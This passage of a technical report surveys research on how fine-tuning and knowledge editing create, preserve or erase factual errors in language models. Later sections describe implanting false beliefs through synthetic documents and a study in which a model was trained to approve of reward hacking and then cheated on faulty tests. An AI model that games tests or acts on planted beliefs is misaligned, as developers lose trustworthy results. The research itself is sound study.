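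The researchers first tested which facts the model already had. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. Many facts fell in between. For Scott McGrew's occupation, the model's most probable answers were film director and actor, but the right answer, journalist, appeared among the random samples.

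They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. A model trained only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right if training stopped early, after five to ten passes. After 50 passes, when it had learned all its training examples, it got 55.8%. A simple equation fitted the results across all the mixtures fairly well:

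accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. The harm also extended to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded an organisation.

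Suppose the rail company's exchanges mention many depots, staff and branch lines that were absent from the parent's pretraining data, and the company trains on them for many passes. The derivative might then get a second engineer's birthplace wrong, even though the parent had it right and the exchanges mention neither engineer.

One possible cause is that a model trained on answers it had no way of producing learns to answer whether or not it has stored anything relevant. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Kang and colleagues consistent with this, in which a fine-tuned model responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answer to each unknown one with "I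 don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions when training stopped early and 55.6% after long training, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% both times. With the original answers, it answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after long training.

Fine-tuning on little-known facts can leave a model less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even if the facts are not new to it. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) built two training sets with the same kinds of question and the same three answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"), but one set covered famous subjects and the other obscure ones. For instance, one asked for the occupation of the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other for that of Edwin Wallock, an actor whose Wikipedia page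 has far fewer readers. The test questions all had other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the famous subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones.

Their explanation is that obscure examples teach the model a shortcut. If it has stored almost nothing about Wallock, the quickest way to get "actor" right is to rely on the word "occupation" and give a common one. Each such example shifts the model's attention from the name to the wording of the question, and the shift applies to all names. Llama trained on obscure subjects did pay less attention to names than Llama trained on famous ones.

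Ghosal and colleagues also analysed a simplified transformer with one layer. They define a fact's salience, S, as the strength with which the subject's own vector points to the answer. The model answers wrongly when attention to the subject's name falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. A more strongly stored fact has a larger S, so it can lose more attention before the model gets it wrong. Similarly, in real models, the choice of training set made little difference to questions about the most famous subjects and more difference as the questions included less famous ones.

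The stored fact remains in the weights throughout, and presumably a stored error would too. If forty pages linked Tolvamäki to Brno only weakly, a model that pays too little attention to his name might answer Helsinki, because many Finns were born there. If the next builder then trained the model on data that restores attention to names, it could answer Brno again. Ghosal and colleagues tested only correct facts, so extending their result to errors is an extrapolation.

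Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, reached a different diagnosis. They trained small models, of 44 million weights by default, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer. When they fine-tuned a model on a new group of invented people, its accuracy on the original group collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new group. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse, so the damage was probably in the MLPs, where the model stores its links between names and attributes.

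Both diagnoses may be right, because the training data differed. Ghosal and colleagues trained on facts that should already have been in the parent model's training data. Zucchet and colleagues added people who were not in the model's original training data. They found no such collapse when they fine-tuned on people from the original group.

The disagreement over timing matters more in practice. The harm came late in PaLM 2, so stopping early avoided most of it. In the small models it came almost at once, and stopping early would have left the damage in place while teaching the model almost nothing new. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. PaLM 2 is much closer to the models that builders use, but early stopping still can't be trusted without checking the result.

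### Names that resemble other names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the competing explanations. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion weights) on 8,000 facts that it reliably got right and 8,000 that were new to it. Its accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. This drop did not occur when they left out the new facts. Larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same trends.

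In the next experiment, the researchers invented places with two kinds of names and assigned each place to a real country. Some names were built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, and by at most 4 points when they were random identifiers.

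A million invented names did more harm than a million identifiers. Neither a lack of capacity nor a habit of guessing should alone produce this difference, because neither depends on the form of the name. Names made by putting fragments of identifiers into the invented ones did an intermediate amount of harm. With 10,000 places of each kind, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing with the similarity between the model's vectors for the invented names and those for real cities.

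Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the picture of a key-value memory that also underlies ROME. Each name has a key, and learning a new fact changes the answers for every other key that overlaps with it:

change in an answer's score for an old name = push towards that answer from the new fact × overlap between the two keys

Suppose that Italy leads Greece by 5 points in the model's scores for Milan, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" pushes the score for Greece up by 3. If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, Greece gains 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points for Milan. Three such places add 6.3, and the model now puts Milan in Greece. Three identifiers with an overlap of 0.1 would add only 0.9. (These numbers are invented. In practice, new facts push towards many different answers and partly cancel out.)

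For many new facts together, the account gives an approximate rule:

probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) )

Here m is the lead of the stored answer over the runner-up, η is the learning rate, S is the sum of the squared overlaps, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. (S and d are unrelated to the quantities in Ghosal's threshold.) The function g decreases, so a fact with a bigger lead is safer. The rule doesn't depend on whether the stored answer is true. If the parent gives Brno a probability of 0.93 and the runner-up, Tampere, 0.02, then m = ln(0.93/0.02), or about 3.8. If the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.38, m is about 0.08, and a little interference could determine which answer the model gives. The rule is only a guide to which facts are most at risk, and the researchers call their account qualitative.

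These were all place names. If people's names behave the same way, training on hundreds of new Finnish engineers would put the parent model's existing facts about Finnish engineers at greater risk than training on any number of booking references.

New material can also turn up in unrelated answers. Sun and colleagues found that after PaLM-8B was trained on one false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, it also used "79" for the speed at which mammals run. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a larger follow-up with 1,320 texts, found that this leakage can be predicted from how probable the key words were before training. Rewriting the new text or pruning the weight updates reduced the leakage by 50% to 95%.

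### Limiting the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent new errors. One is to train only the attention weights and leave the MLPs fixed. In the experiment with 16,000 facts, a model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. It kept 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the MLPs was as harmful as training everything. Attention-only training therefore suits builders who want a new style or task and don't need the model to learn new facts.

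A builder who does need new facts can use self-distillation. The researchers first trained the model briefly on facts it already had, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained on everything with a second term in the loss:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × divergence from the saved copy's probabilities

The number λ sets the strength of the second term, which penalises the model when its probabilities drift from the copy's on the same text. The model still learned the new facts about as well, and its accuracy on held-out facts fell by only 2 points from its peak. Several methods that limit changes to the weights themselves, including LoRA, did much worse, so a builder can't assume that adding a small set of weights preserves the parent's facts. According to Harmon and colleagues, merging models does not reliably prevent forgetting either.

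Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of lists of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 Alpaca examples. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges pairs of answers.

| Training | Answers preferred in AlpacaEval | Held-out factual accuracy, change from peak | Held-out factual accuracy, change from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | – | – |
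| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention-only | 47.2% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning finished 7.4 points below 86.9%, the highest accuracy that any run reached. Only 2.6 of those points were a loss from the base model, and the other 4.8 were an improvement that it could have had but didn't keep. Attention-only training and self-distillation both finished with higher accuracy than the base model. Self-distillation did so without reducing answer quality, while attention-only training reduced it somewhat. The test used one small model, and the facts were not chosen to be about people.

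Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unknown facts from the fine-tuning data prevented most of the late damage without lowering the best accuracy the model reached. Ghosal and colleagues found that training on the better-known half of a dataset worked at least as well as training on all of it. Even a random half worked nearly as well, apparently because the well-known examples in it offset the obscure ones.

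### Telling an old error from a new one

An old error comes from the pretraining text and survives because later training rarely corrects it. Fine-tuning causes a new error by changing the weights that held the right answer or by stopping the model from retrieving it. The two kinds of error can look identical in the derivative, so the builder has to test the parent on the same questions to tell them apart. If both models output Brno, the wrong answer, the error is old. If the parent outputs Tampere, the right answer, and only the derivative outputs Brno, the fine-tuning caused the error.

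If fine-tuning introduced the error, the builder can go back to the parent model, which still has the right answer, and repeat the fine-tuning with better data or one of the protective methods. With LoRA, removing the added weights restores the right answer but also removes everything else the model learned from the fine-tuning.

Going back does not fix an error the parent already had, and the protective methods may make that error more likely to survive. Self-distillation keeps the derivative's probabilities close to the parent's, including the high probability for Brno. Attention-only training does not change the MLPs, which probably store the link to Brno. None of these studies measured how the methods affect a parent's mistakes, but a method that preserves true facts has no obvious way to exclude false ones. Removing an old error requires training that targets it, with the right answer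 supplied from outside the model.

In some mixed cases, fine-tuning changes an answer that was already wrong. For example, the parent model outputs Brno and the derivative outputs Prague. A builder who treats this as ordinary damage and retrains more gently will probably restore the original error, Brno.

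## Edited facts under later fine-tuning

Knowledge editing is convenient for studying inheritance because the editor knows exactly which claim was inserted and what the model answered before. If a builder then fine-tunes the edited model on something else and the answer changes again, the fine-tuning caused the change.

As with other planted claims, the drawback is that the model may store an edit differently from a natural error. Wen and Zhang measured how much this difference matters.

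### Editing methods and their test questions

ROME writes one fact into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* to thousands of facts at once, spread over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Their method, MEMIT, adds this change to the weights W of each layer:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys of all the new facts, one per column. R is the difference between the target values and the values W currently returns, and C again reflects which keys are common in ordinary text. ROME makes the edited matrix return the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total error over new and old facts, which allows small errors in both. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% when the edits were made one after another with ROME.

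Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect old facts more strictly. They multiply the change by a matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the values for those keys stay as they were. In effect, the edit may use only the directions that ordinary text leaves free. (Few directions are completely free, so AlphaEdit also uses those that are nearly so.)

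The two-number example used for ROME shows what this costs. W again has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the first number in a value stands for Brno and the second for Tampere. Suppose that ordinary text uses only the key (1, 0), and that Tolvamäki's key is (1, 0.1). The edit has to turn Brno into Tampere using only the 0.1, so it needs large weights. W′ has the rows (1, −10) and (0, 10). Tolvamäki's key now returns (0, 1), which means Tampere, and the key (1, 0) still returns exactly (1, 0). (This leaves out a penalty that AlphaEdit puts on large changes.)

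AlphaEdit does very well on the usual tests, which researchers run straight after editing. When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, 98.9% of the false answers inserted with AlphaEdit were more probable than the true ones, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

Ordinary fine-tuning on one example produces a gradient, a grid of suggested changes to the weights. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small helper networks on many sample edits to turn that gradient into a narrower change that inserts the fact in a single step and leaves other answers alone. Because the gradient for one example is a single column multiplied by a single row, the helpers can work with those two lists of numbers instead of the whole grid.

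Most of the experiments take their edits from two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. Each record pairs a true answer with a false replacement, so the edit resembles a planted error. The sample record in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. zsRE consists of questions with correct answers, so its edits resemble corrections.

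CounterFact and zsRE also score edits differently. A CounterFact edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both, while a zsRE edit counts only if the new answer is the model's top choice. A bigger drop on zsRE therefore doesn't show that corrections fade faster than errors.

No one seems to have published a count of how many subjects in either dataset are people. CounterFact mixes people with other subjects. The examples in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) include the mother tongue of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and the twin city of Lyon. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) describes a dataset of 3,516 edits, all about people, some of which change a birthplace. The dataset was designed to detect bias in edited models, but it would also suit a study of later fine-tuning.

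### How many edits survive

In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), Cheng, Zhao and colleagues tested more than 200 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to a model and then fine-tuned it on 170,000 commonsense questions, nearly all multiple choice, on topics such as everyday physics and social situations. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

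The models differed sharply. With 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, full fine-tuning took GPT-J's success rate from 99.07% to 97.95%, and Llama 2's from 86.03% to 22.67%. The results for 1,000 zsRE edits were just as uneven:

| Model and editing method | Before editing | After editing | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 23.5% | 99.1% | 84.5–85.3% | 98.7% |
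| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 23.5% | 99.3% | 81.7–84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 32.8% | 77.9% | 43.5–45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 32.8% | 93.1% | 54.5–55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 45.6% | 51.4% | 46.0–46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 45.6% | 93.2% | 50.5–51.5% | 24.4% |

The last column for Llama 2 probably has little to do with editing, because full fine-tuning seems to have broken the model's recall in general. Before editing, the model answered 45.6% of these questions correctly, and after full fine-tuning it scored well below that. After 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Llama 2 preferred the true answer on 75.4% of questions about similar, unedited subjects. Full fine-tuning cut this to 52.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

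LoRA and DoRA give cleaner evidence. Fine-tuning with these methods cut the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2 from 93.2% to about 51%, not far above the rate before editing. The model's score on unedited facts fell only from 34.3% to between 31% and 32%, so the edits faded faster than the knowledge around them. Removing LoRA's added weights should restore the edits, unless someone has merged them into the edited weights.

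Full fine-tuning seems to have almost no effect on GPT-J's edits, but GPT-J also learned much less from it than from LoRA, judging by its scores on the commonsense questions. The edits may have survived partly because the model changed so little.

When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J with LoRA after MEMIT edits from zsRE, the edit success rate fell more when there were more edits, by 10 points with 100 edits, 15 with 1,000 and 30 with 10,000. Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones without fine-tuning. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

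### The edit flip ratio

A success rate can hide losses, because fine-tuning sometimes makes a failed edit work. In one run, the edited model gave Darrieux's mother tongue as "United States", and only after fine-tuning did it give the intended false answer, "English". Cheng and colleagues therefore also define an edit flip ratio:

edit flip ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning but not after it / all edits

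Suppose an editor makes 100 edits and 80 of them work. After fine-tuning, 12 of those 80 have failed, but 6 of the 20 failures now work. The success rate has fallen only from 80% to 74%, while the flip ratio is 12 / 100 = 12%. (The paper's own description divides by the successful edits instead, which would give 12 / 80 = 15%. The formula divides by all of them.)

The idea is useful, but the reported ratios are hard to trust. After 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact and then LoRA, 94.34% of GPT-J's edits still worked. At most 5.66% can have flipped, yet the paper gives a ratio of 22.39%, so the two figures must come from different scoring methods. The paper also swaps the labels for LoRA and DoRA between tables, so its results don't show which removes more edits. Some entries are identical, such as the 22.67% reported for Llama 2 after 100 edits, for an unedited Llama 2 after full fine-tuning,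 and for an unedited GPT-J. The other Llama 2 results under full fine-tuning are similarly low, so the general pattern doesn't depend on that one number.

All the models in the table are old. Cheng and colleagues also tried a 2025 model, a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but MEMIT hardly worked on it. After 10,000 zsRE edits, the success rate was below 4%, down from 24.7% before editing, so there were no edits worth testing under fine-tuning. Editing experiments may be a poor guide to current models because these models can be difficult to edit.

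### Edited facts and pretrained facts

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) included a matched set of facts that the models had learned in pretraining, which Cheng and colleagues did not have. They chose 50 facts from CounterFact to edit and 100 to leave alone. In both groups, the model originally ranked the true answer first, at least 0.1 ahead of the next one.

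Researchers edited GPT-2 XL in four ways: with ROME, with MEMIT in batches of ten, with MALMEN (which, like MEND, uses a trained helper network), and by fine-tuning one layer on the new statement. They then fine-tuned each edited model on one of four kinds of material: web text, true factual statements in the same format as the edits, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or instructions with answers. They removed any text that contained important words from the tested facts, so that the fine-tuning data could not contradict an edit or reinforce a pretrained fact.

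Editing alone reduced the share of pretrained facts that the model got right from 100% to about 80%, and the share stayed near 80% after all four kinds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an unedited model left a similar share. The edited facts started at 100% and usually ended lower. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 37.4% of the ROME edits survived instruction tuning, as did 63.4% of the edits made by fine-tuning one layer and 81.5% of those made with MALMEN. In all three cases, about 82% of the pretrained facts remained.

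Survival also depended on the fine-tuning data. ROME's edits mostly survived poorly, but they survived better than any other method's when the data had the same format as the edits. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to that format. With only 50 edited facts, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 37% and 82% is too large to dismiss.

Tolvamäki's false birthplace, "Brno", came from pretraining, so it belongs with the pretrained facts in this comparison. Wen and Zhang think these facts last longer than edits because the model learned them from varied wordings and spread them over many layers. But only forty near-identical pages supported "Brno", so it resembles the edits in having little variety behind it. If Wen and Zhang are right, it would last longer than an edit but not as long as a typical pretrained fact, though no experiment has tested this.

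### What the model says when an edit fades

Wen and Zhang used ROME to change a model's completion of "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" from Microsoft to Apple, then followed this one edit through fine-tuning on web text.

| Stage | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201, "the" 0.107 |
| After editing | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004, Google 0.001 |
| After 0.4 passes through the data | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179, Nokia 0.004 |
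| After 0.8 passes | Intel 0.183, Apple 0.126, IBM 0.056 |
| After 1.6 passes | Intel 0.254, Nokia 0.210, Google 0.106 |
| After 2 passes | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147, Google 0.080 |

Apple stopped being the most probable answer within a single pass, and Microsoft never returned to the top three. Intel, another technology company, ended up as the most probable answer, although the training text contained nothing about Windows Mobile. On average across all 50 edits, the probability of the edited answer also fell quickly, related words such as another company, country or instrument replaced it, and the original answer stayed improbable.

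Fine-tuning also changed one of the edits about people that Cheng and colleagues examined without restoring the original answer. The original model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked was Paris. An edit changed it to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. But some edits did revert. An edit changed the country of an Indian television series to Poland, and fine-tuning changed it back to India. From a small number of examples, Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the edits that lasted tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano".

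In these tests, the original answer usually didn't come back as the ROME edit weakened. It should have if ROME had only outweighed it, and Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old answer. The model seems to retain only the general type of answer, such as a company or a city. If somebody edited Tolvamäki's birthplace from Brno to Tampere and the edit faded, the model might well give another city, such as Helsinki.

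The Apple example also shows that a builder can't judge how long a correction will last by the probability the model gives it. Under Kaplan and colleagues' proposed rule, a fact is safer when its answer has a bigger lead, m. Here m was ln(0.992/0.004), or about 5.5, after the edit, compared with ln(0.258/0.201), or about 0.25, for Microsoft before it. By that measure the edit should have been very safe, but it was gone in less than one pass. The pretrained facts that lasted had started with much smaller probabilities.

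### Protecting or removing an edit

If an edit sits in a few layers, freezing those layers during later fine-tuning may protect it. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers above layer 40 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the edited facts survived as well as the pretrained ones. When they trained only five neighbouring layers at a time, the edited facts survived least well if those five were centred on the edited layer. The choice of layers made little difference to the pretrained facts, which fits the idea that pretraining spreads facts more widely. However, a model learns its new task more slowly when most of its layers are frozen.

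Cheng and colleagues got less consistent results. In one experiment with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, 90.6% of the edits worked after they fine-tuned all the layers, 57.8% after they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and 60.3% after they fine-tuned only the other layers. On GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, however, more edits worked after fine-tuning only the edited layers (95.8%) than after fine-tuning all the layers (89.9%).

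The two studies may not conflict, because Cheng and colleagues also tuned the layers below the edit, which produce the key. In the small AlphaEdit example, suppose fine-tuning leaves W′ untouched but shifts Tolvamäki's key from (1, 0.1) to (1, 0.05). W′ now returns (0.5, 0.5), a tie between Brno and Tampere. The edit had to use large weights on a small part of the key, so a small shift in that part undoes half of the edit. Such shifts could also help explain why AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's. With 100 zsRE edits on Llama 2, LoRA lowered MEMIT's score by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. This explanation is a conjecture, and neither study measured how far the keys moved.

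### Belief depth

Editing studies mostly test a model by asking it a direct question and checking the answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model treats an implanted claim as it treats the rest of its knowledge. They call this belief depth and break it down into three properties: generality (the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it), robustness (the model keeps to the claim when challenged), and internal representation (the model's vectors for the claim resemble those for true statements).

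The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the editing studies. The claims ranged from the plausible to the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. At least one was about a real person, the golfer Dustin Johnson, who was falsely said to have turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The researchers compared three ways of implanting the claims. One was to state the claim in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions they wrote. Another was AlphaEdit.

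The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. The experimenter starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, and writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 of these documents, each with a marker at the start, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model mentioned the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

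The prompts used to test generality never mentioned the false claim itself. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. The prompted models and the document-trained models usually reasoned from the false temperature, but the AlphaEdit models mostly did not.

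Only the document-trained models did well on the robustness tests. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistake in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often dropped the claim, while document-trained models kept asserting most of theirs and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, though the most absurd claims were fragile. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for longer did not reliably weaken the claims either.

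To test how the model represented the implanted claims internally, the researchers used probes like the one in *Knowingly Wrong*. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classed the claims as true, whether they had been implanted by prompting or by documents. A stricter probe, whose training examples included other implanted claims, picked out most of the false ones. It missed the most plausible of those implanted by documents: all the invented events from after the model's training data ended, and three of the five from shortly before.

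A wrong birthplace for a little-known engineer is closer to those plausible claims than to a new law of gravity. If a natural error behaves like a plausible claim learned from documents, neither an argument nor a probe would reliably expose it. The comparison is less fair to AlphaEdit, which edits single statements. The researchers had to split each description into separate sentences and edit those one by one.

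### Winning an argument and surviving training

A claim that holds up under argument may not survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while argument changes only the text the model is reading. One of GPT-J's MEMIT edits could survive full fine-tuning and still fail at the first sceptical question. It is also possible for a claim learned from synthetic documents to hold up in every debate but disappear after fine-tuning on a few thousand customer-service exchanges. The main experiments in *Believe It or Not* cover argument and longer reasoning, but not a later round of training.

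A claim in a system prompt isn't in the weights, so a derivative can inherit it only if the next builder copies the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about many different false facts, with each document's fact stated at the top, so that the model would treat any fact in that position as something it had learned in pretraining. On some tests this worked nearly as well as training on documents about the one fact being tested, but on others it fell short. A derivative of such a model might inherit the tendency to believe its prompt, but not any particular claim.

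For claims planted through documents, the best evidence on later training comes from the studies of ordinary fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues found that the invented facts about Heritage Pie survived training on trivia questions, and Sun and colleagues found traces of their false claims after thousands of further steps. These results look better than ROME's 37%, but the models, fine-tuning and measures all differed. No study seems to have compared the two methods directly by putting edits and documents with the same claims through the same fine-tuning.

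Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, applied later training to a belief that had passed depth tests. The belief was that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented this view, and the model then approved of reward hacking in answers to direct questions, under adversarial prompts and in debates. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring attempts, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that allowed cheating.

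Models that learn to cheat in this way often begin to misbehave in other ways too. This did not happen when the researchers stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable. They expected the documents to have the same effect, but the document-trained models had higher misalignment scores, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models with no such preparation. In a separate test, models that learned to cheat did pick up particular ethical views that the documents had linked with reward hacking. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can steer later training when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an old one.

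That experiment tested an attitude rather than a fact about a person, and it measured what the model learned next, not whether it still stated the belief. It is still a reason not to rely on depth tests alone. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, which found that the effects of alignment training at a similar stage often did not survive further post-training. A correction has to override an old association, so replacing "Brno" with "Tampere" is closer to the case that went wrong than to the one that worked.

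### Corrections can fade too

Fine-tuning can make edits fade, which is good only if the edits were false. If someone plants a false claim about Tolvamäki in a parent model and puts the model online, a builder who fine-tunes it might remove the claim by accident, but can't count on that. After 1,000 false CounterFact edits were made with MEMIT and the models were fine-tuned with LoRA or DoRA, about 94% of the false answers in Llama 2 and 99% in GPT-J were still more probable than the true ones.

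Now suppose the false birthplace is natural and the parent's developer uses an edit to correct it. The developer asks the parent where Tolvamäki was born, gets the correct answer, "Tampere", and releases the new version. The rail company then fine-tunes that version on messages about ticket refunds, and the derivative outputs "Helsinki". The developer's test was sound but covered only the parent. The company has no reason to ask the derivative about Tolvamäki, because nothing in its data mentions him.

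Editing the parent model first can also make later fine-tuning less effective. Cheng and colleagues compared 144 edited and fine-tuned models with fine-tuned models that had not been edited, and 122 of the edited models did worse on their new tasks. The loss was usually moderate, but one edited Llama 2 model scored 36.1%, compared with 79.9% for the unedited version.

A builder can avoid both problems by fine-tuning first and editing last. This protects only that one derivative, and the edit is at risk again if anyone fine-tunes the model further. In a family like Gemma, which has more than 100,000 published variants, each builder would also have to know about the error and repeat the correction.

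## Training a derivative to correct an error

Suppose a user tells the rail company that its derivative gives the wrong birthplace for Tolvamäki. The company now knows the right answer and controls the weights, so it could fine-tune on the right answer, use preference tuning to reward accurate text, edit the single fact, or make the model unlearn what it has stored about him.

### Fine-tuning on right answers

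The most direct test of the first approach used HalluHunter, a tool that turns facts from the public database Wikidata into questions and records which ones a model gets wrong. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024), which introduces the tool, describes fine-tuning Llama 2 13B Chat on 900 questions it had missed, mixed with general instruction data. The researchers then asked about the same facts in a different format. For example, if the model had missed a multiple-choice question about Napoleon's native language, they asked it a yes-or-no question about the same fact. A model that had only memorised the training question should fail this test.

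Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.5%, so the share of wrong answers fell from 64.7% to 31.5%, a net reduction of about half (51%). The paper does not separate the remaining wrong answers into old errors and new ones, so its results don't give an inheritance rate. Before this training, the model could already answer about a third of the questions once the format changed, so some of its mistakes were not false beliefs in this report's sense.

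On 500 yes-or-no questions about other facts, accuracy hardly changed (35.2% before, 35.5% after). But HalluHunter generates equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, so guessing should score about 50%. Something other than missing knowledge, perhaps answers in the wrong format, was probably lowering the score and could hide damage from the training. Corrections also train the model on answers it did not give before, and Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on such answers causes errors elsewhere. Correcting one birthplace should do little harm, but correcting thousands might do more.

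In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured how much text it takes to change a model's answer from true to false, the opposite of correcting an error. They continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) on news items, forum posts and other texts about 52 general-knowledge facts. Some texts gave the true version of a fact, such as that hockey players hit a puck, and others gave a false one, such as that they hit a ball.

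When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so the models were switching answers and not just becoming less certain. To follow the switch, the researchers tracked

preference = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

which is positive when the model favours the truth. It often stayed steady for a long stretch of training and then changed sign abruptly. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps.

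Repeated correct text should be able to change "Brno" to "Tampere" in the same way, but this is an inference, because the experiment only moved models away from the truth. The correction could be easier, since only forty pages support "Brno", or harder, since Churina and colleagues found that answers about specialised facts changed less than answers about common ones.

If the inference holds, a builder who stops just before the flip will see almost no effect and may wrongly conclude that the training doesn't work. If half of the company's documents about Tolvamäki still gave Brno, most of the answers might not change. The company also can't just repeat the correction thousands of times, because in the experiment commonsense reasoning became much worse, and after long training the models kept the new answers but produced repetitive fragments when asked to justify them. The changes were also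 less stable in Russian than in English, the training language, so a correction in English may need a separate test in Finnish.

### Preference tuning for accuracy

Preference tuning doesn't need a list of known errors. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used it to make biographies more accurate:

1. They chose 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing, and had the model write ten short biographies of each.
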